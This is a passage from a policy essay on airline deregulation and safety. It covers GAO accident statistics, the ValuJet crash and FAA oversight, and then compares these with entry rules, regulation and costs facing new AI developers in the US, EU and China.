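The 1.3 percent chance of a result at least this bad probably overstates the strength of the evidence. It applies to the group that looked worse, and dividing airlines into several groups makes it more likely that one will look unusual. The calculation is also valid only if accidents are independent, but one of the three airlines involved had two of the four accidents, perhaps for related reasons. With one fewer accident, the chance of a result at least as bad would have been 6 percent.

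The Department of Transportation and the FAA complained that the numbers were too small for a fair comparison. GAO replied that it had counted every accident, so its rates were the actual ones. That establishes what happened between 1990 and 1994, but four accidents are too few to show whether the new airlines were more dangerous or just less lucky. The Department went too far, though, in calling the comparison biased against new airlines, because small numbers can make a rate too low as easily as too high.

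### Whether a few airlines caused the problem

Of the 29 new large airlines, 26 had no accidents, a pattern that would be likely even if all 29 had been equally dangerous. They averaged about 10,200 departures each over the five years. At a rate of 1.35 accidents per 100,000 departures, an airline of that size has an 87 percent chance of having no accidents, so about 25 of the 29 would be expected to have none. The 26 accident-free records are therefore weak evidence that a few bad companies gave the rest a poor reputation.

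An individual airline's safety record is unreliable, even for airlines much larger than the new ones. The FAA data study ranked eight major airlines by death risk over three overlapping decades. A different airline ranked first in each decade, and each of those airlines ranked in the bottom half in the other two.

Enforcement actions give somewhat better evidence of clustering because there were more of them. The FAA takes such action when it suspects an airline has broken the rules, and most cases end with no more than a warning or a letter of correction. It began 190 actions against new large airlines. Ten companies accounted for 141 of these, and eight had none. But those ten may also have made more flights than the others.

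### Incidents and enforcement by age

GAO also counted incidents, such as engine malfunctions and landing gear failures, that did not cause enough harm to qualify as accidents. It left out events beyond an airline's control, such as bird strikes. It studied 2,879 incidents, compared with 201 accidents. The table shows the results for new large airlines by year of operation, with rates per 100,000 departures.

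| Year of operation | Departures | Accidents | Incidents | Incident rate | Enforcement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,030 | 0 | 1 | 3.7 | 85.1 |
| 2 | 112,435 | 1 | 14 | 12.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 115,325 | 0 | 9 | 7.8 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 14,826 | 2 | 5 | 33.7 | 161.9 |
| 5 | 26,021 | 1 | 5 | 19.2 | 42.3 |
| All new large airlines | 295,637 | 4 | 34 | 11.5 | 64.3 |
| Established large airlines | 33,539,748 | 102 | 1,721 | 5.1 | 7.8 |

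New large airlines had more than twice the incident rate of established ones. They had 34 incidents, compared with the roughly 15 they would have had at the established airlines' rate. That difference is too large to be due to chance if the incidents were independent and both groups reported them equally well. GAO acknowledged that airlines may have underreported incidents.

The yearly figures do not reliably show how an airline's safety changes as it ages. The low rate in the first year is based on one incident, and the high rate in the fourth year on five. The figures for each year also cover different groups of airlines, because an airline that started in 1993 had not reached its fourth year by the end of the study.

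New commuter airlines made over six times as many departures, and their incident rate changed more smoothly from year to year. It rose from 5.6 in the first year to 8.4 in the second and 11.6 in the third, then fell to 7.4 and 4.8. Established commuter airlines averaged 5.8. If this pattern is real, a new commuter airline was more likely to have an incident after a couple of years than when it first opened. FAA officials suspected rapid growth was the reason but had not studied the question.

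The largest difference was in enforcement actions, which new large airlines faced about eight times as often per departure as established ones. This may be partly because the FAA inspected them more than three times as often, which gave it more chances to find violations. But new airlines still faced about two and a half times as many actions per inspection, a calculation GAO did not make. This comparison is also rough because FAA offices differed in how readily they took action.

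### Savage's comparison

Savage compared jet airlines from 1991 to 1995 on three measures. A pilot deviation occurs when a pilot breaks a flight rule or doesn't follow a controller's instructions. The rates are per 100,000 departures.

| Airlines | Accidents and incidents | Near midair collisions | Pilot deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established jet airlines | 5.05 | 0.99 | 2.46 |
| New jet airlines | 7.59 | 1.70 | 1.48 |
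| Larger commuter airlines | 2.38 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

New airlines had 50 percent more accidents and incidents than established jet airlines and more near midair collisions, but 40 percent fewer pilot deviations. All the differences were statistically significant. Savage noted that the difference in near collisions might reflect where the new airlines flew, and that an airline in a near collision is not necessarily at fault.

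Savage called this a quick analysis and thought a more careful one would probably show that recent new airlines were less safe. He cited GAO's report in support, but the two studies agree partly because they cover mostly the same years and probably many of the same incidents.

Savage also counted Midwest Express and America West as established airlines, although Higgins's thesis had counted them as new. This was reasonable by the 1990s, since they had been flying for years, but it means that surviving airlines gradually leave the "new" group. A high accident rate among new airlines in two different decades therefore cannot show whether the same companies became safer with age or the more dangerous ones went out of business.

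### Fatal accidents in the 1990s

GAO's report gives less detail about fatal accidents. New airlines had five of the 45 fatal accidents between 1990 and 1994, or 11 percent, although they made about 4 percent of all departures. These figures don't show that being new was the cause, because they combine large airlines with commuters, which had a higher rate of fatal accidents. Some of the accidents also had little to do with passengers' safety. Twelve of the 45 killed one person, and in eight of those the victim was not on the plane, including an airline employee who walked into a propeller.

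The study period ended before the accident that drew the most attention to new airlines. In May 1996, a DC-9 flown by ValuJet, a low-fare airline started in October 1993, crashed near Miami, killing all 110 people on board. If GAO's data had run through 1996, the new airlines' record would have included that crash, but also two more years of flights.

GAO warned against concluding that new airlines were unsafe, but recommended that the FAA watch them more closely. It also wanted a better definition of an accident, since the existing one covered both a broken bone and a crash that killed everyone on board. According to GAO, the NTSB published a new accident classification in February 1997.

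### The effect on the industry's overall risk

A group of airlines raises the overall accident rate by its share of flights multiplied by its extra risk. New large airlines made 0.87 percent of the departures by large airlines in GAO's study, and their accident rate was about 4.45 times the established airlines' rate, an excess of 3.45. Multiplying the share by the excess gives an increase of 3 percent. GAO did not make this calculation either, but its totals confirm the result, because including the new airlines raises the rate from 0.304 to 0.313 accidents per 100,000 departures.

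A change this small would not be visible in the national figures, so the national record could improve even if new airlines had serious safety problems.

Barnett and Higgins found a much larger effect. Rose reports their estimate that the death risk on all domestic jet flights fell from 1 in 2.5 million between 1971 and 1978 to 1 in 7.4 million between 1979 and 1986. For the established airlines alone, it fell to 1 in 11.8 million. These figures imply that the new airlines made nearly 5 percent of the flights and raised the overall risk by about 60 percent. Barnett and Higgins concluded that the new airlines had cut the recent progress in safety by nearly half. That conclusion depends on the same few crashes as their comparison of new and established airlines.

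Savage's estimate that new airlines caused 1.3 extra deaths a year assumes a much smaller difference in safety. At the large airlines' average of 17.7 deaths per million departures, the new airlines' 145,000 departures a year would have led to about 2.6 deaths. Savage assumed that new airlines were 50 percent more dangerous, because they had 50 percent more accidents and incidents.

Nobody knows whether deaths rise in proportion to incidents. The same method gives about 9 extra deaths a year with GAO's accident ratio for large airlines, and about 28 with Barnett and Higgins's factor of twelve. Even 28 is far below the 205 to 307 road deaths a year that Savage thought deregulation prevented, though it is slightly above McKenzie's lowest estimate of 27.

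## What made some entrants unsafe: money, growth, contracting and inspection

A new airline is more likely than an old one to be short of money, employ inexperienced crews, grow quickly and pay other companies to maintain its planes. Any of these could make it dangerous, and so could government inspectors' failure to notice them.

### Profits and accidents

An airline that is losing money can cut costs by putting off repairs or training, and the consequences may not appear for years. Its owners also have less to lose in a crash. Suppose that $2 million of extra maintenance would cut the chance of a crash by 2 percentage points, and that a crash would cost $200 million. Leaving insurance aside, the maintenance prevents an expected loss of $4 million, so a rich airline should pay for it. But if the company is worth only $20 million, its shareholders can lose no more than that in a crash, and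 the same maintenance is worth just $400,000 to them.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether poor finances made airlines less safe. She followed 35 large passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986, and compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes, as a share of revenue). She used the previous year's margin because a crash costs money, which could make unsafe airlines look unprofitable even if poor finances had not caused their accidents. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and industry-wide changes.

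Rose's main estimate implies that a profit margin 5 percentage points higher went with about 5 percent fewer accidents. The 95 percent range runs from about 10 percent fewer to slightly more, so this result alone is weak evidence. The relationship was clearer when she compared each airline with its own record in other years. She took this as evidence against the idea that some airlines have good managers who produce both profits and safety. But the comparison doesn't rule out that a decline in an airline's management hurt both.

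The table shows the fall in accidents that Rose's coefficients imply for a 5-point rise in margin.

| Size of airline | All accidents | All accidents, each airline compared with itself | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11% | 13% | 26% |
| Medium | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Large | 0% | 3% | 13% |

Only the middle column's figures for small and medium airlines are statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. "Small" is relative, because Rose left out commuter airlines.

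Rose found a stronger pattern in incidents, using reports from 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986. At small airlines, a profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents. At large airlines, higher profits were associated with more incidents, which is hard to explain unless profitable large airlines reported them more fully. If struggling small airlines hid some of their incidents, the true effect of poor finances was larger than Rose estimated.

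Earlier studies had found little connection between profits and accidents, but they covered only the trunk airlines over short periods. Evans's study covered more airlines and produced nearly the same estimate as Rose's, but with less precision. Poor finances therefore probably made smaller airlines somewhat more dangerous.

But the effect of margins on accidents is too small to explain much of the gap between new and established airlines. New large airlines had about 4.5 times the accident rate of established ones in GAO's figures for the early 1990s. On Rose's highest estimate for all accidents at small airlines, new airlines' margins would have to be more than 50 percentage points lower than those of established airlines to produce that gap. Margins would have to be 25 points lower even to double the accident rate.

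### Experience and the Air Florida crash

Rose measured an airline's experience by the total distance its planes had flown. An extra billion miles was associated with about 22 percent fewer fatal accidents, and an extra 2.5 billion miles with 63 percent fewer incidents. She found no clear effect on total accidents.

An airline that makes 100,000 flights a year, each 500 miles long, needs 20 years to fly a billion miles. On Rose's estimate, its first five years would reduce its fatal accident rate by only about 6 percent. Her measure therefore separates large, old airlines from the rest better than it shows how quickly a new airline learns. It also leaves out the experience of individual pilots, whom a new airline can hire from an old one.

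The NTSB listed the pilots' limited experience of flying jets in winter as a contributing factor in the Air Florida crash of January 1982. The plane took off in snowy weather, struck a bridge and fell into the Potomac River. The NTSB found that the crew had not turned on the engines' anti-ice system and had taken off with snow or ice on the wings. Ice in the engine sensors made the engines appear to be producing more thrust than they were, and the captain continued the takeoff after the first officer questioned the readings. The NTSB also noted that Air Florida had expanded quickly and promoted pilots to captain sooner than was normal in the industry.

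Air Florida had been flying for years before 1978, so the company's age was a poor guide to its crews' experience. Experience did not eliminate the danger either, since a jet from USAir, one of the old local service carriers, crashed at LaGuardia in 1992 after taking off with ice on its wings.

### How fast ValuJet grew

Growth was a more obvious problem than money at ValuJet, the low-fare airline whose DC-9 crashed near Miami in 1996. The airline does not appear to have been short of money, since in October 1995 it agreed to buy 50 new MD-95 jets and took options on 50 more.

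ValuJet began flying from Atlanta on October 26, 1993, with two planes and eight flights a day. The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the official report on the airline's 1996 crash, puts ValuJet's fleet at 10 planes in March 1994, 22 that December, 48 in 1995 and 52 by May 1996.

The executive who took charge of flight operations and maintenance in June 1994 told investigators that he found poor maintenance records and "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth." Early in 1995, he and the company's president agreed to add no more than 18 to 21 planes a year, but the fleet grew by about 26 that year.

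The FAA struggled to keep up with ValuJet, which was training about 40 pilots a month from about August 1995. The FAA inspector in charge of overseeing its flight operations had one assistant, who spent nearly all his time testing those pilots, and the inspector had to borrow more staff from other inspection units. But he testified that he had no right to ask ValuJet to slow down, because it was doing everything the rules required.

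The manager of the FAA's Atlanta office asked for more inspectors. His superiors refused because their staffing model showed that the office had enough people and perhaps too many. The model did not account for how fast an airline was growing.

### Contractors and their contractors

ValuJet's own mechanics did only routine maintenance. The airline contracted with 21 outside companies, three of which did the heavy maintenance, the most thorough inspections and repairs. The manager of the Atlanta office said this made the airline hard to supervise. At a traditional airline, inspectors could often walk across the street to watch maintenance and training, but ValuJet's contractors worked all over the country.

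SabreTech, a Miami repair company, was one of the three that did heavy maintenance, and it also relied on contractors. In early 1996 it began work on three MD-80 jets for ValuJet. Of the 587 people who worked on them, 442 came from outside labor firms. About 36 percent of these temporary workers held a mechanic's license, compared with 66 percent of SabreTech's own employees on the job. The rules required a license only for people directly in charge of maintenance.

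ValuJet audited SabreTech's Miami facility in February 1996 and asked for a written response to the problems it found, but had received none when Flight 592 crashed three months later. ValuJet also had three representatives at the facility, two of them contractors themselves, but its agreement with SabreTech barred all three from supervising the workers.

No FAA inspector overseeing ValuJet's maintenance completed an inspection of SabreTech before the crash. One tried in January 1996, but left after a few hours to deal with a problem at another contractor.

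### The warnings before the crash

The FAA already had plenty of evidence of trouble at ValuJet. In October 1994 its inspectors found 35 violations, according to GAO. One plane had made more than 140 flights with a leaking hydraulic line. The two most serious violations led to a fine of $8,500. Another detailed inspection in September 1995 found 58 violations.

In a report on February 14, 1996, maintenance specialists at FAA headquarters recommended that the agency consider immediately putting ValuJet through safety certification again. A member of their staff told the Atlanta office about some of their concerns, but the office did not receive the report until after the crash. A senior headquarters official testified that he had not known about the report, but the manager responsible for it said he had given the official a copy.

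The FAA's Atlanta office began a 120-day review of ValuJet on February 22, after mishaps in January that included a hard landing in Nashville and a plane running off a runway in Atlanta. Another plane ran off a runway in Savannah on February 28. The next day the office told the airline that it did not seem to have a structure to handle its rapid growth. The office also froze the lists of aircraft and airports that ValuJet could use, which stopped the expansion. The NTSB later judged that the FAA should have seen the need for this earlier.

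In the first week of the review, ValuJet had 132 maintenance delays, about three times its weekly average in January. Closer inspection may have caused some of the increase. By May 1 the FAA had carried out 306 inspections, but none at the three companies that did ValuJet's heavy maintenance.

### Flight 592

On May 11, 1996, a ValuJet DC-9 left Miami for Atlanta carrying boxes of chemical oxygen generators that SabreTech had removed from the MD-80s. The generators supply oxygen to passengers' emergency masks through a chemical reaction that gives off intense heat. SabreTech's workers should have fitted safety caps to keep the generators from going off. They had not, but someone had signed paperwork saying the caps were in place. The boxes carried no hazard labels, and ValuJet had no authority to transport the generators.

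At least one generator went off and started a fire in the cargo hold. The FAA did not require smoke detectors or fire suppression in this type of hold, which relied on a limited air supply to smother a fire. But the generators produced their own oxygen. The plane crashed in the Everglades about ten minutes after takeoff, killing all 110 people on board.

The NTSB blamed the crash on SabreTech's failure to prepare and identify the generators properly, ValuJet's failure to supervise its contractors, and the FAA's failure to require smoke detection and fire suppression. It also criticized the FAA for weak monitoring of ValuJet's heavy maintenance. The FAA had known of five earlier fires started by oxygen generators, one of which destroyed a DC-10 on the ground in Chicago in 1986. Yet its inspections for hazardous cargo fell from 7,593 in 1993 to 3,073 in 1995.

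Three days after the crash, the FAA's administrator, David Hinson, denied that low-cost airlines were less safe than the major ones. "When we say an airline is safe to fly, it is safe to fly," he told a Senate committee, as FlightGlobal (1996) reported. On June 18, after a month of intensive inspections, ValuJet agreed to stop flying and pay the FAA $2 million toward the agency's costs.

At a House aviation subcommittee hearing a week later, Representative James Oberstar pointed out that at least 13 of the 34 incidents cited in the agreement had happened before the crash. Representative Bud Shuster asked why, if ValuJet was unsafe, the FAA had not grounded it six months earlier. He noted that the decision had followed a meeting at the White House and suggested that politics might have influenced it.

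ValuJet started flying again on September 30 with a much smaller fleet. In July 1997 it announced a merger with AirTran Airways. The combined airline took the AirTran name, and Southwest bought it in 2011.

### Growth and contracting as causes

The ValuJet crash is strong evidence that contracting can be dangerous when an airline does not supervise the work. Growth contributed less directly. The NTSB concluded that ValuJet had outgrown its ability to oversee maintenance, and better oversight might have caught the missing caps or the mislabeled parts.

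But little about the accident was specific to new airlines. SabreTech's repair station had held an FAA certificate since 1969, first under earlier owners, and an established airline could have hired it. The rules for cargo holds were the same for old and new airlines. American Airlines had an accident in 1988 after accepting a drum of hazardous material that the shipper had not identified.

In 1984, a special FAA program assessed 327 airlines and inspected 43 of them in depth. GAO reported in 1987 that airlines with safety deficiencies usually had at least one of several characteristics, including heavy use of contractors, rapid expansion, poor internal audits, and financial or labor problems. So nine years before ValuJet existed, the FAA already had a list of warning signs that would fit it. Such a list is useful to inspectors, but it cannot show how much each characteristic raises the risk,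 because many safe airlines may share them.

### Where the inspectors went

The same FAA program found 1,361 problems at the 43 airlines. The agency's task force attributed 917 of them to the FAA's own inadequate or ineffective routine inspections.

Between 1978 and 1985, the number of scheduled airlines rose from about 250 to 325. But from 1981 to 1983, the FAA reduced its inspector positions from 1,748 to 1,494. Its local offices gave priority to certifying new airlines, so inspections of existing ones suffered. GAO checked 92 airlines' records for fiscal year 1984 for 28 types of inspection that the FAA later made mandatory. No airline had received all 28, and overall, inspectors had done only about half of them.

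The Secretary of Transportation reversed the cuts in 1984, and the FAA planned to have 1,975 positions by 1987. It expected new inspectors to need two to four years of training and experience to become fully effective.

Even with more inspectors, the FAA did not reliably focus on the airlines with the most problems. In its 1996 report, GAO found no clear pattern between how often the FAA inspected an airline and how many problems the airline had. Seventeen airlines accounted for 85 percent of the incidents and enforcement actions among new large airlines, yet the FAA's inspection rate for these seventeen ranged from once every two flights to once every 66. ValuJet's incident rate through 1994 was 40 percent above the average for new large airlines, but the FAA inspected it about a third as often as the average airline in that group, or roughly as often as an established airline.

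Frequent inspections may prevent incidents, which complicates GAO's comparison. Inspectors could have concentrated on the riskiest airlines and made them look no worse than the rest. That does not explain the record of ValuJet, which had more incidents and fewer inspections.

The number of inspections was also a poor measure of how well the FAA knew an airline. The FAA made 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet in about two and a half years but largely ignored the companies that did the airline's most demanding maintenance. The FAA inspector assigned to SabreTech visited every week or so but was also responsible for 30 other certificate holders.

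### Safety and promotion

Some critics thought the FAA was too close to the airlines because the law required the government to promote air commerce as well as make it safe. After the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña proposed dropping the duty to promote air commerce. Shuster called this a red herring, since the law already made safety the FAA's main mission. Congress rewrote the mandate that October to give safety the highest priority.

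Some evidence supports the critics' view. GAO found that local FAA managers in the early 1980s had prioritized new certifications partly because of industry pressure. It also reported that since 1990 the FAA had put more emphasis on gaining airlines' cooperation than on punishing them. But cooperation can be a sensible way to learn about problems that airlines might otherwise hide. In ValuJet's case, a rigid staffing model and a report that never reached the right office explain much of the delay, even if the FAA had no wish to protect the airline.

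### What the FAA changed after 1996

In September 1996, an FAA task force finished a 90-day review of how the agency inspected airlines. It called for closer surveillance of new airlines for at least their first five years, a national team to help certify them, and better oversight of contractors. Airlines would have to list every company that did substantial maintenance for them and audit each one.

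The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory on Status of the Federal Aviation Administration's 90-Day Safety Review* (1998) found that the FAA and the Department had carried out only nine of the 31 recommendations by March 1998. The FAA had added 146 inspectors and the new rules on contractors were in place, but 12 other recommendations were behind schedule. Officials had also closed four recommendations without doing what the task force intended, and the FAA had to reopen them.

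The FAA combined many of the remaining changes in a new Air Transportation Oversight System. Inspectors would draw up a plan for each airline and change it when data showed new risks, instead of giving every airline much the same spot checks. The FAA planned to start with the ten largest airlines and newly certified ones. In 1999, GAO judged that the system largely addressed past criticisms of the inspection program, but that the FAA still had problems to fix.

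For airlines outside the legacy group, the FAA also used a program in which teams of inspectors looked for trends and risks. GAO (2005) considered teams generally more effective than individual inspectors, but found that the FAA had not fully implemented its risk-based approach. The FAA never developed the safety measures for individual airlines that GAO had wanted it to publish for travelers.

In 2008, critics faulted the FAA for letting Southwest fly planes overdue for fuselage inspections. Southwest was 37 years old, so weak oversight extended beyond new airlines. The Secretary of Transportation appointed an independent team to examine the FAA's safety culture, as team members wrote for the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). The team endorsed the country's basic approach to aviation safety and made 13 recommendations, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Peters Announces New Steps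 to Improve FAA's Aviation Safety Program* (2008).

These evaluations mostly examined whether the FAA had improved its methods. They are much weaker evidence about whether the changes made new airlines safer. That would be hard to establish anyway, because few airlines started and crashes became rare.

### Whether free entry was to blame

Without the 1978 Act, ValuJet would almost certainly not have existed. Even if the CAB had let it in, it would have needed permission for each new route and could hardly have grown from two planes to about fifty in little more than two years. Critics of free entry can also argue that the FAA was bound to fall behind, because an airline can add planes every month while the government has to fund new inspectors and then spend years training them.

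The details of the ValuJet case point more toward weak oversight. The FAA used existing powers to stop the airline's growth in February 1996, so it could have acted sooner. It could also have inspected SabreTech or required smoke detectors without restricting entry. The government chose to reduce the number of inspectors after 1981, while the number of airlines was rising.

The CAB's old entry test would have been a crude substitute for these measures. It would probably have kept ValuJet out to protect Delta's business in Atlanta, whether or not ValuJet could maintain its planes. A better test could have covered maintenance directly. The FAA's 1996 review found that the Department of Transportation's application form had no question about whether a new airline planned to use contractors, or which of its managers would oversee them.

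Blaming weak oversight is less reassuring if governments seldom expand it in time. Free entry would then keep producing airlines that inspectors could not properly supervise, even if better supervision was possible in principle. Regulators could leave entry open but let airlines expand only when they can handle the growth. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's plans after the 1996 review included limits on how fast new airlines could grow. Under such limits, ValuJet could still have started with two planes, but the FAA could have made it fix its maintenance records before it had fifty.

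## What an AI developer needs in order to enter

No agency in the United States or the European Union decides whether the public needs another AI developer. A company can start training a general-purpose model, one that can do many different kinds of task, without the equivalent of an airline's economic authority. It also needs little safety authority. An airline can't carry passengers until the FAA certifies it, but most rules for AI developers only require them to publish or report certain things. China is the main exception.

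Most of these rules cover only "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Lawmakers usually identify them by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California's threshold is 10^26 operations.

### Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Developers can release a model without the Commission's approval, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them and order them to withdraw a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*,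 a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its computing threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A developer must publish a report on a frontier model's intended uses and limits by the time it releases the model, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

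The law sets few standards for the framework's quality. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complied by publishing a bare-bones document that described its practices in general terms (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version adopts some of California's key definitions but differs in other ways, one of which resembles an entry rule. A large developer must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must identify the company and, if it is privately held, its owners (Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). The developer must also pay a share of the department's costs. This is closer to registering a business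 than to passing an FAA inspection, because the statement covers who owns the company, not whether its model is safe.

Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring outside audits. Bullock doubts the audits will work well, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and auditors may compete to be the least troublesome.

### What Washington requires

Congress has debated overriding the state laws but has not done so. The draft Great American AI Act, which Bullock examined, would block for three years state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models and create federal disclosure and audit rules in their place. Its sponsors introduced the frontier-model part separately in July as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, committees had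 approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The executive branch has relied on voluntary arrangements. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section on this arrangement authorizes a mandatory license. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some critics feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system.

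Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the public entirely. The Department lifted the controls on June 30, after the company agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 but limited it to selected partners at the government's request. It got permission for a broad launch in July.

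The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. The group is a frequent critic of the administration, but Bullock also describes the Fable decision as a de facto licensing regime. The description fits what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI better than the legal position. OpenAI agreed to the request, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Export controls let the government stop a release, but they did not create a general duty for developers to apply for permission.

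A developer facing such a system would have less information than an airline facing the CAB, which had a published test and held hearings. The administration had not published its framework by October 13, so outsiders did not know which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Most newcomers are probably unaffected, because their first models are unlikely to be among the best at hacking.

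The White House also reached an accord with six companies in September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by the end of January. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A new developer does not have to join the accord to compete with these companies.

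### Registration in China

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, treats registration as a condition of launching a chatbot.

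A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. The model must also answer most of the harmless ones, so refusing everything would fail. Much of the test concerns political content, which has no equivalent in an FAA inspection.

This registration requirement is the closest thing to a license in any large AI market, but it has not closed the market as the CAB did. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025. That total doesn't show how many applicants the regulator turned away or how many companies never applied. A company that uses a model only internally does not need to register it.

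| Rule | Before release | After release | Does an official approve the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation, copyright policy and, above 10^25 operations, notice to the Commission | Continued testing and incident reports | No |
| California SB 53 | Report on the model, at the latest on release | Incident reports and yearly review of the safety framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Ownership statement from large developers | Incident reports within 72 hours | No |
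| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days of government access, if the developer agrees | None | Not formally |
| White House accord | None | Audits and internal controls at the six companies | No |
| China's generative AI rules | Security assessment and registration | Continued supervision | Yes, in practice |

### Models below the threshold

A computing threshold works as an entry rule only if the most capable models exceed it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

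If Kaplan counted operations the way California does, those models are not frontier models under SB 53, and Anthropic has no legal duty to publish the reports the law requires on them. The company would still be a frontier developer if any of its models had crossed the threshold. A newcomer could train a model as capable as some of Anthropic's best without ever crossing the threshold, and so stay outside the law. This becomes easier as training methods improve.

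The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it should cover many of these models, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. The June executive order avoids the problem by testing what a model can do. But a developer may not know that until training is finished, whereas it can estimate its computing use before training. California's Department of Technology has to recommend by January 1, 2027, whether the state should change its definitions.

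### Computing power and money

The law therefore keeps few developers out, but the cost of training might keep others out. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $139 million. With 20,000 chips, it would last almost five months. A run of 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million.

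Besides the final training run, a developer pays for failed experiments, data, staff and the computers that serve its customers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier research. DeepSeek also had backing from a hedge fund that already owned thousands of chips.

Investors have given some new AI developers far more money than any airline founder could expect. Former OpenAI staff founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised about $2 billion in 2025 before releasing a product. JetBlue, an unusually well-funded airline, started with about $130 million. Money on this scale goes mainly to founders who are already famous in the field, so it is better evidence that a few dozen people can enter than that entry is easy.

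Chips are somewhat like aircraft, because a developer that leaves the market can sell them or stop renting them. A trained model is more like an airline's spending on advertising, because the developer can seldom recover the cost by selling it. The model loses value quickly once a competitor releases a better one.

### Why falling costs help some newcomers more than others

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of about 13 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in one year and $6 in two.

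Epoch AI gives the example of a PhD-level science test. Scoring 75 percent on it cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. This example is not typical, because the average rate would give only about a 47-fold fall over 18 months.

It also measures the cost of running a model, not of developing one. Cheap models help a company that builds products on them, but a developer has to recover the cost of training before competitors offer the same ability for a fraction of the price. To charge more than those competitors, the developer has to keep training better models, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

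A newcomer can enter more cheaply by copying an existing model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can download them and train the model further. A newcomer can also train its own model on a better model's answers, which researchers call distillation. In March 2023, a Stanford team used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to train a small chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. Later research found that such imitations copied the original's style better than its knowledge or reasoning.

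Copying lets a company get close to the frontier without paying for all the research behind it, but doesn't easily put the company ahead. Copying also depends on other developers continuing to publish their weights or sell access to their models. Most large developers' terms of service forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model.

### Staff and distribution

Ben Cottier of Epoch AI and his colleagues found in 2024 that chips and research staff were the largest costs of training models such as GPT-4. Staff are also the easiest asset to lose. Several founders of Thinking Machines Lab left for OpenAI in January 2026, less than a year after the company's public launch. A new airline could hire laid-off pilots in a recession, but there has been no comparable surplus of people who know how to train a frontier model.

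A newcomer then has to reach customers. Google can put its models into its search engine and Android phones, and Meta can put its own into WhatsApp. Business customers are easier to win, since a programmer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. This makes them less loyal than a business traveler with a frequent-flyer account, which helps the newcomer win them but also lets them leave it just as quickly.

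Many businesses buy models through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also develop models or own stakes in companies that do. American and United were in a similar position when they owned the reservation systems that travel agents used to look up competitors' flights. Like the airlines, the cloud companies have an incentive to favor their own products, though that doesn't mean they do.

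### Which developers have come and gone

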